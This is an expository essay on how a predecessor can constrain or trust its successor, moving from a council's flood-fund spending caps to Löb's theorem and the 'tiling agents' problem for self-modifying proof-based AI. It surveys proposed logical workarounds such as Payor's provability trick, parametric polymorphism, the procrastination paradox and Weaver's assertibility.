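Suppose the next council has to fund flood defences in ten neighbourhoods, each with its own need θ and an equal allowance, and would like to overspend by b in every one. If the charter requires it to spend exactly half of the combined allowance, its best option is to divide the money as an unbiased council would, giving more to the neighbourhoods that need more. The expected loss is about 0.008 per neighbourhood whatever b is, compared with 0.083 if each had to receive half its allowance. This protection disappears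 if the council wants to favour the neighbourhoods where its supporters live, because it can move money to them without changing the total.

All these rules assume that the successor has to obey them. Suppose b is 0.25 and the cap is 75%, but the next council can repeal the cap if it accepts some political damage. It keeps the cap as long as it can spend within 20 points of what it wants. Otherwise it repeals the cap and borrows if necessary. This happens whenever θ is above 0.7, or in about three years out of ten. The expected loss is 0.055, compared with 0.042 under a firm cap and 0.063 with no cap, so the possibility of repeal removes about two thirds of the cap's benefit.

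Repealing the cap does not help in any emergency the predecessor imagined. Even if the right decision is to spend the whole fund, the cap would make the council spend 25 points too little, and repeal would let it spend 25 points too much. Repeal could help in an emergency larger than the predecessor imagined. A supermajority threshold for repeal would therefore protect the cap best if the predecessor imagined the emergencies correctly.

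### What the predecessor has to know

To set a cap, the council must estimate how much money its successors may need and how biased they will be. Other devices require different knowledge, so a council might choose the one that relies on what it knows best. Delegation theory mostly compares sets of permitted decisions, and this comparison adds devices that the theory treats less often.

A sunset clause could end the trustees' power after five years unless the council renews it. The present council could adopt the clause without estimating the trustees' bias, but it would need some idea of how much harm they could do in five years and whether those years would reveal anything about their judgement. A flood with a 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance of occurring within five years, so the next council would probably have to decide on renewal without having seen the trustees handle one.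 If the fund returned to the ordinary budget when their power expired, a majority that wanted a tax cut could get access to the money by doing nothing.

A delay, such as sixty days between a decision and the payment, works if temptation fades faster than emergencies develop, so the council needs to know how quickly each happens. A delay would help Ana, who chooses well from a distance, and it would give residents time to notice and oppose a bad decision. But a council that steadily wants to spend 25 points too much will still want to after sixty days, and a cracked dam may not last that long.

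If two people have to approve each proposed payment, the predecessor needs to know less about the payments but more about the approvers. Suppose each approver accepts 20% of bad proposals and rejects 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad proposals will get past both, but 19% of good ones will be rejected. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rates will stay at 20% and 10%, the same as with one approver.

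The second approver also needs their own information. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. If the trustees propose a payment and an auditor must approve it using only the trustees' report, the trustees largely control the result. Giving the auditor independent engineers would reduce that control, but it might discourage the trustees from looking for problems themselves. Aghion and Tirole find that giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative, but the principal loses some control.

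The council could combine these devices so that no single estimate matters too much. Its charter might let the trustees spend 20% of the fund immediately, up to 65% after sixty days, and more only with the approval of engineers they did not appoint. The trustees could then start pumping water from behind the cracked dam at once and ask the engineers to approve the cost of rebuilding it.

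## Löb's theorem and why an agent cannot certify its equal

A predecessor that wants its successor to do more than respect a spending cap could build one that acts only when it can prove that its action serves the predecessor's goal. The successor could then find plans that the predecessor never considered, but the predecessor would have to rely on the successor's proofs. If both use the same axioms and rules, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the predecessor from proving, in the straightforward way, that it can rely on those proofs.

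### What a theory can express about its own proofs

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules, so a machine can check it line by line. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, counting, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. Under this principle, a statement is true of every number if it is true of 0 and its truth for any number guarantees its truth for the next one.

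PA's sentences are all about numbers, but numbers can stand for sentences and proofs, much as a computer stores any document as a string of digits. Kurt Gödel used such a code in 1931. It turns the claim that a given list of lines is a correct proof of a given sentence into a claim about two numbers, which anyone can check by calculation. For any sentence φ, logicians write □φ for the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ".

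"PA proves φ" is a fact about PA, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language that PA may or may not prove.

The soundness schema consists of the sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. Each means that if the theory proves φ, then φ is true. Mathematicians generally believe that everything PA proves is true of the ordinary counting numbers, so they would accept all these sentences for PA. But PA itself proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

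Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives an intuitive reason why PA cannot always prove □φ → φ. PA's axioms describe the ordinary numbers, but they also fit structures that contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, □φ can hold because one of the extra numbers meets the definition of a code for a proof, even though the proof it codes has infinitely many steps. φ may then be false in that structure. If it is, PA cannot prove □φ → φ, because PA can prove only what holds in every structure that fits its axioms.

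### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be PA, or any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

For example, T proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If T cannot prove the conjecture, it cannot prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" either. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

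Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel had constructed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and shown that a consistent theory cannot prove it. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that asserts its own provability is provable. Either answer seemed to fit what H claims. Because H is equivalent to □H, T proves □H → H, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, T proves H.

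The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with a fallacious argument that Santa Claus exists. The argument uses a sentence S, which reads "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

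Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". It uses a sentence S, often called the Löb sentence, that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that T's language contains such a sentence. Ross's complaint that self-reference has no meaning does not apply, because S is an ordinary statement about numbers. The proof also needs three facts about provability:

- *Checking.* If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Anyone who has a proof of φ can confirm by calculation that it is correct, and T can reproduce the calculation.
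- *Joining.* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, placed one after the other, give a proof of ψ.
- *Repeating.* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the checking rule again, but now T itself proves that the rule works. The details take about a dozen pages.

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The table lists what else T proves.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | The choice of S |
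| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | Checking, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | Joining, from line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | Joining, from line 4 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | Repeating |
| 7 | □S → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | Checking, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

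The first seven lines hold for any sentence φ, true or false, and show that if S is provable, then φ is provable too. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from "φ is provable" to "φ". This gives line 9, "if S is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. By the checking rule, T can also prove that S is provable, and φ follows from this and line 9.

The Santa Claus argument would "prove" anything because it doesn't need a step like line 8. Löb's argument can't go past line 7 unless T proves that if φ is provable in T, then φ.

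Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Its instance of the soundness schema is "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that it is consistent, let alone that everything it proves is true.

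### A parent and a child with the same theory

Suppose a program manages the council's reserve and can replace itself with a faster program. Its goal, G, is that the fund pays every valid flood claim on time. In the model that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published in 2013, the present program is the parent and its replacement is the child. The parent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G. It gives the child the same goal and rule. The child may also do nothing, which the model treats as harmless. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove in T that whatever the child does will achieve G.

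The natural proof has three steps:

1. For every action, if the child takes it, then T proves that it achieves G.
2. For every action, if T proves that it achieves G, then it does achieve G.
3. Therefore, for every action, if the child takes it, it achieves G.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the child's code. The child may search for plans by any method, but its last component checks the proof that comes with each plan and blocks the plan if the proof contains an error. The parent does not have to know which plans the child will find, so this part of the argument is consistent with the Vingean principle.

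The argument fails at step 2, the soundness schema for sentences of the form "this action achieves G". By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for a given action only if it can prove that the action achieves G. So the parent would have to evaluate each action itself, which is the work it was building the child to avoid.

The parent cannot rule out the bad actions either. Suppose the child could give the whole reserve to a property developer, and T easily proves that this would not achieve G. The parent still has to show that the child will never do it. The child would do it only if it found a proof in T that the gift achieves G, and T would be inconsistent if it proved both. To prove that no such proof exists, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, which it cannot do, by Gödel's theorem.

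Giving the parent the missing step as an axiom would make its theory inconsistent. Suppose a new theory takes as axioms its own soundness schema, □φ → φ for every φ, where □ refers to proofs in the new theory. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every φ, including "giving the reserve to the developer achieves G". A parent that used this theory would approve any child and any payment. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier post, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, that a system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, and that this might cause trouble for AI systems that modify themselves.

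The difficulty arises even when the child has no separate proof checker. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a line of agents that all use PA. Each agent can continue, quit or explode, and it looks for proofs about how good each choice would be, starting with the best possible outcome. Ideally the line would continue forever, but the order in which the agents search can leave one of them unable to rely on the next.

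### Acting on the news that a proof exists

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a parent machine that may act once it has established some sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The parent knows exactly how the assistant works, so it can conclude that A is provable, but it cannot conclude from this that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

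The machine can have the same problem without an assistant. It might find a short proof that a proof of A exists, even though the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

The designer can remove both problems by changing the machine's instructions so that proving "A is provable" permits whatever proving A would permit. The designer, who believes that T is sound, then supplies the trust that the machine cannot justify. Weaver shows that this change is not enough, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Proving either half would permit the action, but proving the combined statement does not.

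A similar gap appears with statements about every number. Suppose the reserve's manager may invest in a bond only if it proves that the fund will pay its claims in every future year. The manager might prove that, for each year, a proof exists that the fund will pay in that year. But it cannot conclude from this that the fund will pay in every year unless it knows that those proofs are sound.

Weaver proves that no consistent theory T containing PA can always close this gap. T can prove that every case of the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T" is provable in T. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows that it doesn't. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement about n. So if T could always pass from "each case is provable" to "each case is true", it would prove its own consistency.

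In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), the logician Artemov argues that mathematicians should accept some proofs that stop before this last step. He would count a general claim as proved if there is a procedure that produces a PA proof of each case, together with a PA proof that the procedure always works. He holds that PA can prove its own consistency in this sense. Gödel's theorem rules out only what he calls compact proofs, in which the proofs of all the cases rely on the same finite set of axioms.

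Artemov's proposal is about what people should accept as a proof. It adds no theorems to PA, so a parent that needs to prove the single sentence "every action my child takes achieves G" is no closer to doing so. A designer could let the parent act on procedures like Artemov's instead, but then the trust would again come from the designer.

### Children with weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that a weaker theory is sound. Let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T added as axioms. The schema must include statements about numbers in general, so that T+1 can infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, T proves φ(n)". The new axioms cover proofs in T, not proofs in T+1, so T+1 avoids the contradiction that arises when a theory contains its own soundness schema. T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on.

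A parent that uses T+3 can complete the three-step argument for a child that uses T+2. That child can build another that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. The last child has the parent's original problem, since it cannot approve a child that also uses T. It cannot approve one that uses T+1 either, because T+1 contains all of T, so a proof that T+1 is sound would also show that T is sound.

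In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) show what the extra strength can require in a working system. They added the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. To justify it, they had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove there is one. With that assumption, they could construct inside the system a collection of objects of which everything provable in the original system is true.

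A parent could start with a stronger theory, such as T+1000, but if each version replaces itself once a day, the line still reaches T in less than three years. To avoid choosing a number, the parent could use T+ω, which contains the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and all the rest. It can then prove that T+n is sound for any particular n, because the next theory in the sequence contains the axioms it needs. But the parent has to build its child with a particular theory. If it picks T+1,000,000, the line reaches T after a million more replacements and can go no further.

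It would help if the child could use T+ω too. Any proof in T+ω is finite, so it uses axioms from only finitely many of the theories and is already a proof in some T+n. The parent could rely on the proof if it knew n in advance, but it doesn't. To cover every proof the child might find, the parent would have to prove that T+n is sound for all n, which would mean proving that T+ω is sound. Löb's theorem rules this out, so, as in Weaver's example, the parent can prove that each T+n is sound but can't prove that all of them are.

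Theories beyond T+ω do not solve the problem. A parent that uses T+ω+1 can build a child that uses T+ω, but that child must then pick a finite n and build a child that uses T+n. The labels on these theories are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so a line of descendants whose ordinals decrease must also end, whichever ordinal it starts from.

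Each child also loses some of its parent's mathematical strength. One example, where T is PA, comes from a game in which a player fights a hydra, a branching tree with heads at its tips. On each turn the player cuts off a head, and the hydra grows extra copies of part of the branch where the head was. The number of copies can increase from turn to turn, so the tree may become enormous. But the player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut the heads in.

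For any particular height of hydra, PA can prove that the player wins, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. T+1 can, because PA proves that such a proof exists for every height, and the added axioms allow T+1 to infer the general claim from this. If a plan were safe only because every such game ends, a parent that uses T+1 could approve the plan, but its child could not.

A child that uses PA can still approve a grandchild limited to a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, although that grandchild would be weaker again. PA has infinitely many axioms, since it has a separate induction axiom for each statement, and Artemov points out that PA proves the soundness of any fixed, finite set of them.

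A parent with T+10,000,000,000 would seem to have enough descendants for any practical purpose, and managing a flood reserve will probably never require theorems about hydras. A designer who wanted only a long line of similar programs might therefore accept this solution. But it does not let a parent approve an equal, and it gives every new version a weaker theory than the one before, even when the new version was built to improve on its predecessor.

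### What the theorem leaves possible

Löb's theorem limits trust in all of a theory's proofs at once, but anyone can still check a particular proof. Artemov notes that for any particular list of lines p and any sentence φ, PA proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". If p is a proof of φ, PA proves φ by the steps in p. If p is not, PA proves this by calculation, and the whole statement follows because its "if" part is false. Gödel noticed this in 1938, but his remarks were not published until 1995.

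A parent could therefore stay in charge and require the child to submit a proof before each action. This is safe as far as T is sound, and it lets the child do the hard work of finding proofs. But the parent must keep running for as long as the child does, and it can permit only actions whose proofs it has time to check.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a similar arrangement for software that can inspect and modify itself. Each modification would have to carry a proof, so that people could prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes. She thinks advances in verification and in large language models make the idea worth revisiting. People outside the system who trust the logic can conclude that every accepted change has the properties its proof establishes. The system would need the soundness schema again if it had to reach the same conclusion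 about all its future changes using the same logic.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that the child is untrustworthy. If T is sound and the parent has read the code correctly, every action the child takes will achieve G. The parent refuses to build the child only because it cannot prove this. Even a proof in T of T's own soundness would offer little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own soundness, so a person who doubted T would want evidence from outside it.

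The result also depends on the three rules of provability used in its proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs follow weaker rules. They never believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something. The repeating rule on line 6 therefore does not hold for them, and Löb's theorem does not follow. The paper presents these weaker rules as a better description of humanlike agents, which seems plausible. They do not help a parent that acts on proofs in PA, because provability in PA obeys all three of the original rules.

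A legislature is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem would apply to the council only if its members accepted exactly what follows from a fixed list of axioms, and no legislature reasons like that. Councillors can expect their successors to be sensible because they have watched them work, or because voters can remove them. That expectation may be wrong, but logic does not forbid it. When councillors cannot be sure about the next council, it is because they do not know its aims or what it will face.

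Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing their paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared the work to figuring out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Doing so would not produce a usable chess program, but someone who could not do it would not understand the game well enough to write one. He granted that the comparison might not hold for self-modifying AI.

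Yudkowsky chose proofs because small risks add up over many changes. If each change to a program had an independent 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 100 changes did so would be about 63%. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true. He thought this might matter for some kinds of change early in an AI's development, because they would happen inside a computer chip, where events are much more predictable than in the outside world.

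*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that this certainty is an illusion. An agent must start by assuming how likely different environments are and how reliable its own memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The objection is strong against proofs that a payment will achieve some result in the town, whose axioms would have to describe the weather. It is weaker against a proof about what a piece of code computes, although that proof still assumes that the chip works as designed.

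In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one critic doubted that the work would matter even if the mathematics was right, because there were so many possible AI designs that research on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start somewhere, and that a precise model lets them say exactly what it fails to do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, also study the proof-based model while accepting that real agents are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone. Löb's theorem cannot settle this dispute. An agent that relied on probabilities would not need a proof that its child will achieve G, but it would still need some reason to expect good decisions from a program whose reasoning it could not follow in detail.

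## Logical ways round the obstacle

Researchers have proposed several designs that let an agent that relies on proofs still approve an equal. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) offers a toy problem for comparing them. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts as its successor a program Y, whose source code it can read. X is a winner if it accepts chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on without end. Any other program is a loser. To set aside limits on computing power, the problem lets X find out at once whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence.

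A program that never needs to improve can win easily. It can accept chocolate and refuse every successor, or accept only a successor with exactly its own source code. But a program that accepts only its own code would refuse a copy that differed only by a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

A more general design accepts chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, this program is a winner, yet it refuses its own copy. Before X could accept the copy, PA would have to prove that X is a winner. X's successors are the programs that PA proves to be winners, so PA would have to prove this:

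*For every program Y, if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner.*

This is the soundness schema for claims about winners. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove it only if PA also proved that every program is a winner, even one that refuses chocolate.

### Asking for a proof instead of the truth

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, repairs the design by changing what X has to prove about a successor. He calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good, in this same sense. X accepts Y when PA proves that Y is good. For X to accept its own copy, PA now has to prove that X accepts chocolate, and also this:

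*For every program Y, if PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good.*

The two halves are identical, so the proof is trivial. The old definition required X's successors to be winners, and PA could not infer that a statement was true from the fact that it was provable. The new definition requires only that a proof exists, and X checks this before accepting any successor.

The definition of "good" refers to itself only inside the phrase "PA proves", which Gödel's methods allow. A reader of Payor's post worried that several properties might fit such a definition, so that X would trust its exact copy but refuse a program built on another version. The reader withdrew the objection because of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that two versions agree about every program. Then any successor that is provably good under one version is provably good under the other. Each version depends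 only on what is provable about successors, so the two versions do agree. This argument works inside PA, so PA proves that if the versions provably agree, they agree. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

X can now prove that every successor it accepts will be provably good, but PA still cannot prove that X is a winner. Someone who believes that PA is sound can complete the argument from outside. If X accepts Y, PA proves that Y is good, so Y is good. Y therefore accepts chocolate and only provably good successors, and the same reasoning applies to each of them. As with the machines in the previous section, this assurance depends on the designer's trust in the proof system.

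The repaired program accepts everything the original design would have accepted, as well as the original design itself. But it rejects some programs it should accept. Payor's example, Z, accepts chocolate and accepts Y when PA proves that *there is a proof* that Y is good. If PA is sound, Z is as safe as X, because any proof that PA proves to exist does exist. But for Z to count as good, PA would have to prove that whenever it proves such a proof exists, one does. This is the soundness schema again, so X rejects Z.

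Payor calls the repair brittle and credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. The repair works because the extra "provably" comes exactly where the successor runs its own proof search. He suspects the underlying reason is that a proof of fixed length cannot guarantee that later proofs of every length are correct, but can show that each later decision will come with its own proof. He admits he does not yet have a clear explanation.

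### Comparing the successor with oneself

The 2017 post treats accepting a successor as a kind of cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Players that are programs able to read each other's code can reach other outcomes. The post compares refusing every successor to always defecting, and accepting only an exact copy to cooperating only with an exact copy.

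Programs that cooperate on the basis of proofs suggested another design, in which X could accept Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X's own copy passes this test, but so does every other program. By definition, if X accepts Y, then X can be a winner only if Y is one. Suppose PA proves that X accepts Y. Then PA also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which is X's condition for accepting Y, so X accepts Y. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y, even if Y refuses chocolate.

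The post avoids this by counting steps. A program loses within one step if it refuses chocolate, within two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y when PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, meaning that for every number n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y. The previous argument now fails because, if X accepts Y and can't lose within n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n − 1 steps, one short of what X requires.

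X accepts its own copy, since no program can lose faster than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. If PA is sound, X is itself a winner. It accepts chocolate, so it can't lose within one step. No successor it accepts can lose within one step either, so X can't lose within two. Then its successors can't lose within two, so X can't lose within three, and so on. Each stage assumes that PA is sound, so PA can't carry out the argument. X can prove that its copy is no worse than itself, but not that either of them is a winner.

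The post also reports a variant proposed by someone named Wei, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. A copy of X also passes this test. But successors can never become more permissive, so X would refuse a successor that used a stronger theory to recognise more winners.

### Trust up to an unspecified number

In the descending chain of theories, a parent that uses T+3 can build a child that uses T+2, so the chain ends after a few generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes an idea of Benja Fallenstein's, called parametric polymorphism, that leaves the number unspecified, so a proof has to work whatever the number is. Programmers use the term for code that works the same way on any type of data.

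One way to set this up is to add a symbol κ to PA, standing for a number that no axiom specifies. For every statement φ(κ), the new theory also has this axiom:

*If this theory proves φ(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

The theory's new axioms state that whatever it proves is true, but with one subtracted from κ. That subtraction is enough to avoid the contradiction that follows when a theory contains its own soundness schema. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they assert nothing. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the new axioms assert when κ is 6. The same step works from each number to the next, so the new axioms are true whatever κ is.

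In the chocolate problem, X can accept Y when this theory proves that Y can't lose within κ steps. To accept its own copy, X needs a proof that X can't lose within κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, X accepts chocolate, and it accepts only successors that the theory proves can't lose within κ steps. By the new axiom, each such successor can't lose within κ − 1 steps, so X can't lose within κ steps. Every generation can use the same theory, so none becomes weaker than the one before.

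Someone outside who knows that the axioms hold for every value of κ can conclude that X never loses. X cannot draw this conclusion itself. It has shown that its line is safe for κ steps, but the theory can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the theory would then prove its own consistency.

### Putting a task off forever

An agent that trusted its successors more freely might never do what it was built to do. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation the next day. The agent reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. If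 it trusts tomorrow's argument, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies every day, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In their model, the agent has a default action, here pressing the button, and does something else only if it can prove the alternative is at least as good. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that its successor's arguments are sound, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and a way round the obstacle might bring it back.

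A different default can instead block every rewrite. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that a rewrite is better, and otherwise stays as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a "proof" that led it to the best possible plan. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than staying the same.

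The chocolate and button examples test trust in different ways. If a line of programs ever refuses chocolate, it does so after a finite number of steps. If a line never presses the button, there is no day on which it has definitely failed, because a later program could still press it.

Payor's definition shows why the difference matters. Under it, a program is good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good in the same sense. A lazy program that always hands over to its own copy is good exactly if it is provably good. The claim that it is good is a Henkin sentence, which asserts its own provability, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. The lazy program therefore passes the test, although no program in its line ever presses the button. Belief in PA's soundness doesn't help, because the claim PA has proved is true but doesn't imply that any program acts.

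A deadline fixes this. If each handover uses up one of ten permitted days, and a program that reaches the deadline without pressing the button isn't good, PA can no longer prove that the lazy program is good. It can still prove this of a program that waits nine days and presses the button on the tenth.

The same paradox limits sequences of theories. The 2013 paper contains an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. This would let a line of agents continue indefinitely, but *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) notes that these theories are unsound, although consistent. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains why choosing a different sequence would not help. If such theories extend PA, the only structures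 that satisfy their axioms contain extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

The button example shows why. Suppose the agent presses the button on day n unless theory n + 1 proves that a later version will. Then theory n proves that some version of the agent presses it on day n or later. Either the agent presses it on day n, or theory n + 1 proves that a later version will, in which case one does, because theory n + 1 is sound. Since this holds for every n, the agent always finds the proof it needs to wait, and no version ever presses the button. Every theory has therefore proved a statement that is false of the ordinary numbers. That statement can be true only in a structure where some version presses the button on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

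In Fallenstein's own sequence, all the theories are sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent. That is enough to justify trust in claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false, such as "this program never refuses chocolate". If that claim is false, the program refuses chocolate at some point, and any theory that contains PA can prove that it did. A theory that also proved the claim would be inconsistent. An agent that knows the next theory is consistent can therefore believe any such claim that the theory proves, and can approve successors indefinitely.

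No finite wait can refute "Someone will eventually press the button", so it isn't a claim of this kind. The agent stops trusting exactly those promises that allow procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent can still compare plans by their total reward, if later rewards count for less and the discounted total is finite. After any given day, the remaining discount weights limit how much reward a plan could still add. The claim that one plan is at least as good as another then becomes an infinite list of inequalities, each of which a finite calculation can check. This is a substantial gain, but each version of the agent still has to use a different theory from its predecessor's.

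### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver takes another approach to the machine that can't act on the fact that a proof exists. He gives it the term "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer "A is assertible" from any sentence A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false.

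Weaver adds these rules to a theory such as PA, together with an axiom that the theory's basic axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that everything it can prove is assertible, including whatever it proves about assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system doesn't prove that everything it can prove is *true*.

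With the missing rule, the machine could prove both the sentence L, "this sentence is not assertible", and its opposite. If L holds, then L is not assertible. But from L the machine may also infer that L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so the machine concludes that L is false, which means that L is assertible. If it could go from "L is assertible" to L, it would now have proved L as well. Without that rule, the argument stops at "L is assertible".

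To make these proofs useful, Weaver lets "A is assertible" permit every action that A permits. A machine that learns that a proof of A exists may then act without checking the proof. If it proves "either A is true or A is provable", it may also act as A permits, because each half implies that A is assertible. The manager that could prove separately for each year that the fund would pay can now conclude that it is assertible that the fund will pay every year, and buy the bond.

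Weaver proves that if the original theory's axioms are true, the new system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent theory, but Weaver's system for that theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

These rules work for an assistant that only proves theorems. X could build a faster program to study Y's code and could act on that program's report without rereading the proof. Weaver's simplest advice is to keep self-modifying machines to such cases, perhaps by limiting which parts of their code they may rewrite. A successor that acts by itself is a harder case, because X has to approve all its decisions in advance.

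For that case, Weaver has X prove only a weaker statement, in which "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the claim that the goal comes about. X's successor needs κ₂ repetitions, the next one κ₃, and each number is one less than the number before. All the machines can then use the same theory, and each can approve the next. But no ordinary whole number can decrease forever, so these numbers must come from a structure that also contains nonstandard ones. Weaver admits this and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large, unspecified number. X never proves outright that it and its successors will keep accepting chocolate. Weaver's rule also seems to allow procrastination when the goal is open-ended, such as pressing the button, because X has to know only that its successor will act, and building another successor counts as an action.

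### Giving up a condition of Löb's theorem

The logics in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drop the repeating rule, which for a person means that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. The paper keeps the other conditions of Löb's theorem, including self-referential sentences, because people can reason about such sentences and an advanced artificial agent presumably could too. It argues that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow these sentences.

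The logic replaces the repeating rule with a requirement that an agent believe φ only if, as far as its beliefs go, it might *know* φ. Löb's theorem then fails for belief, so the agent can believe "if I believe that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner" without already believing that Y is a winner. X needed this sort of trust, but the logic only permits it. X would still need a reason to think its beliefs about successors were reliable, and it might not know what all those beliefs were.

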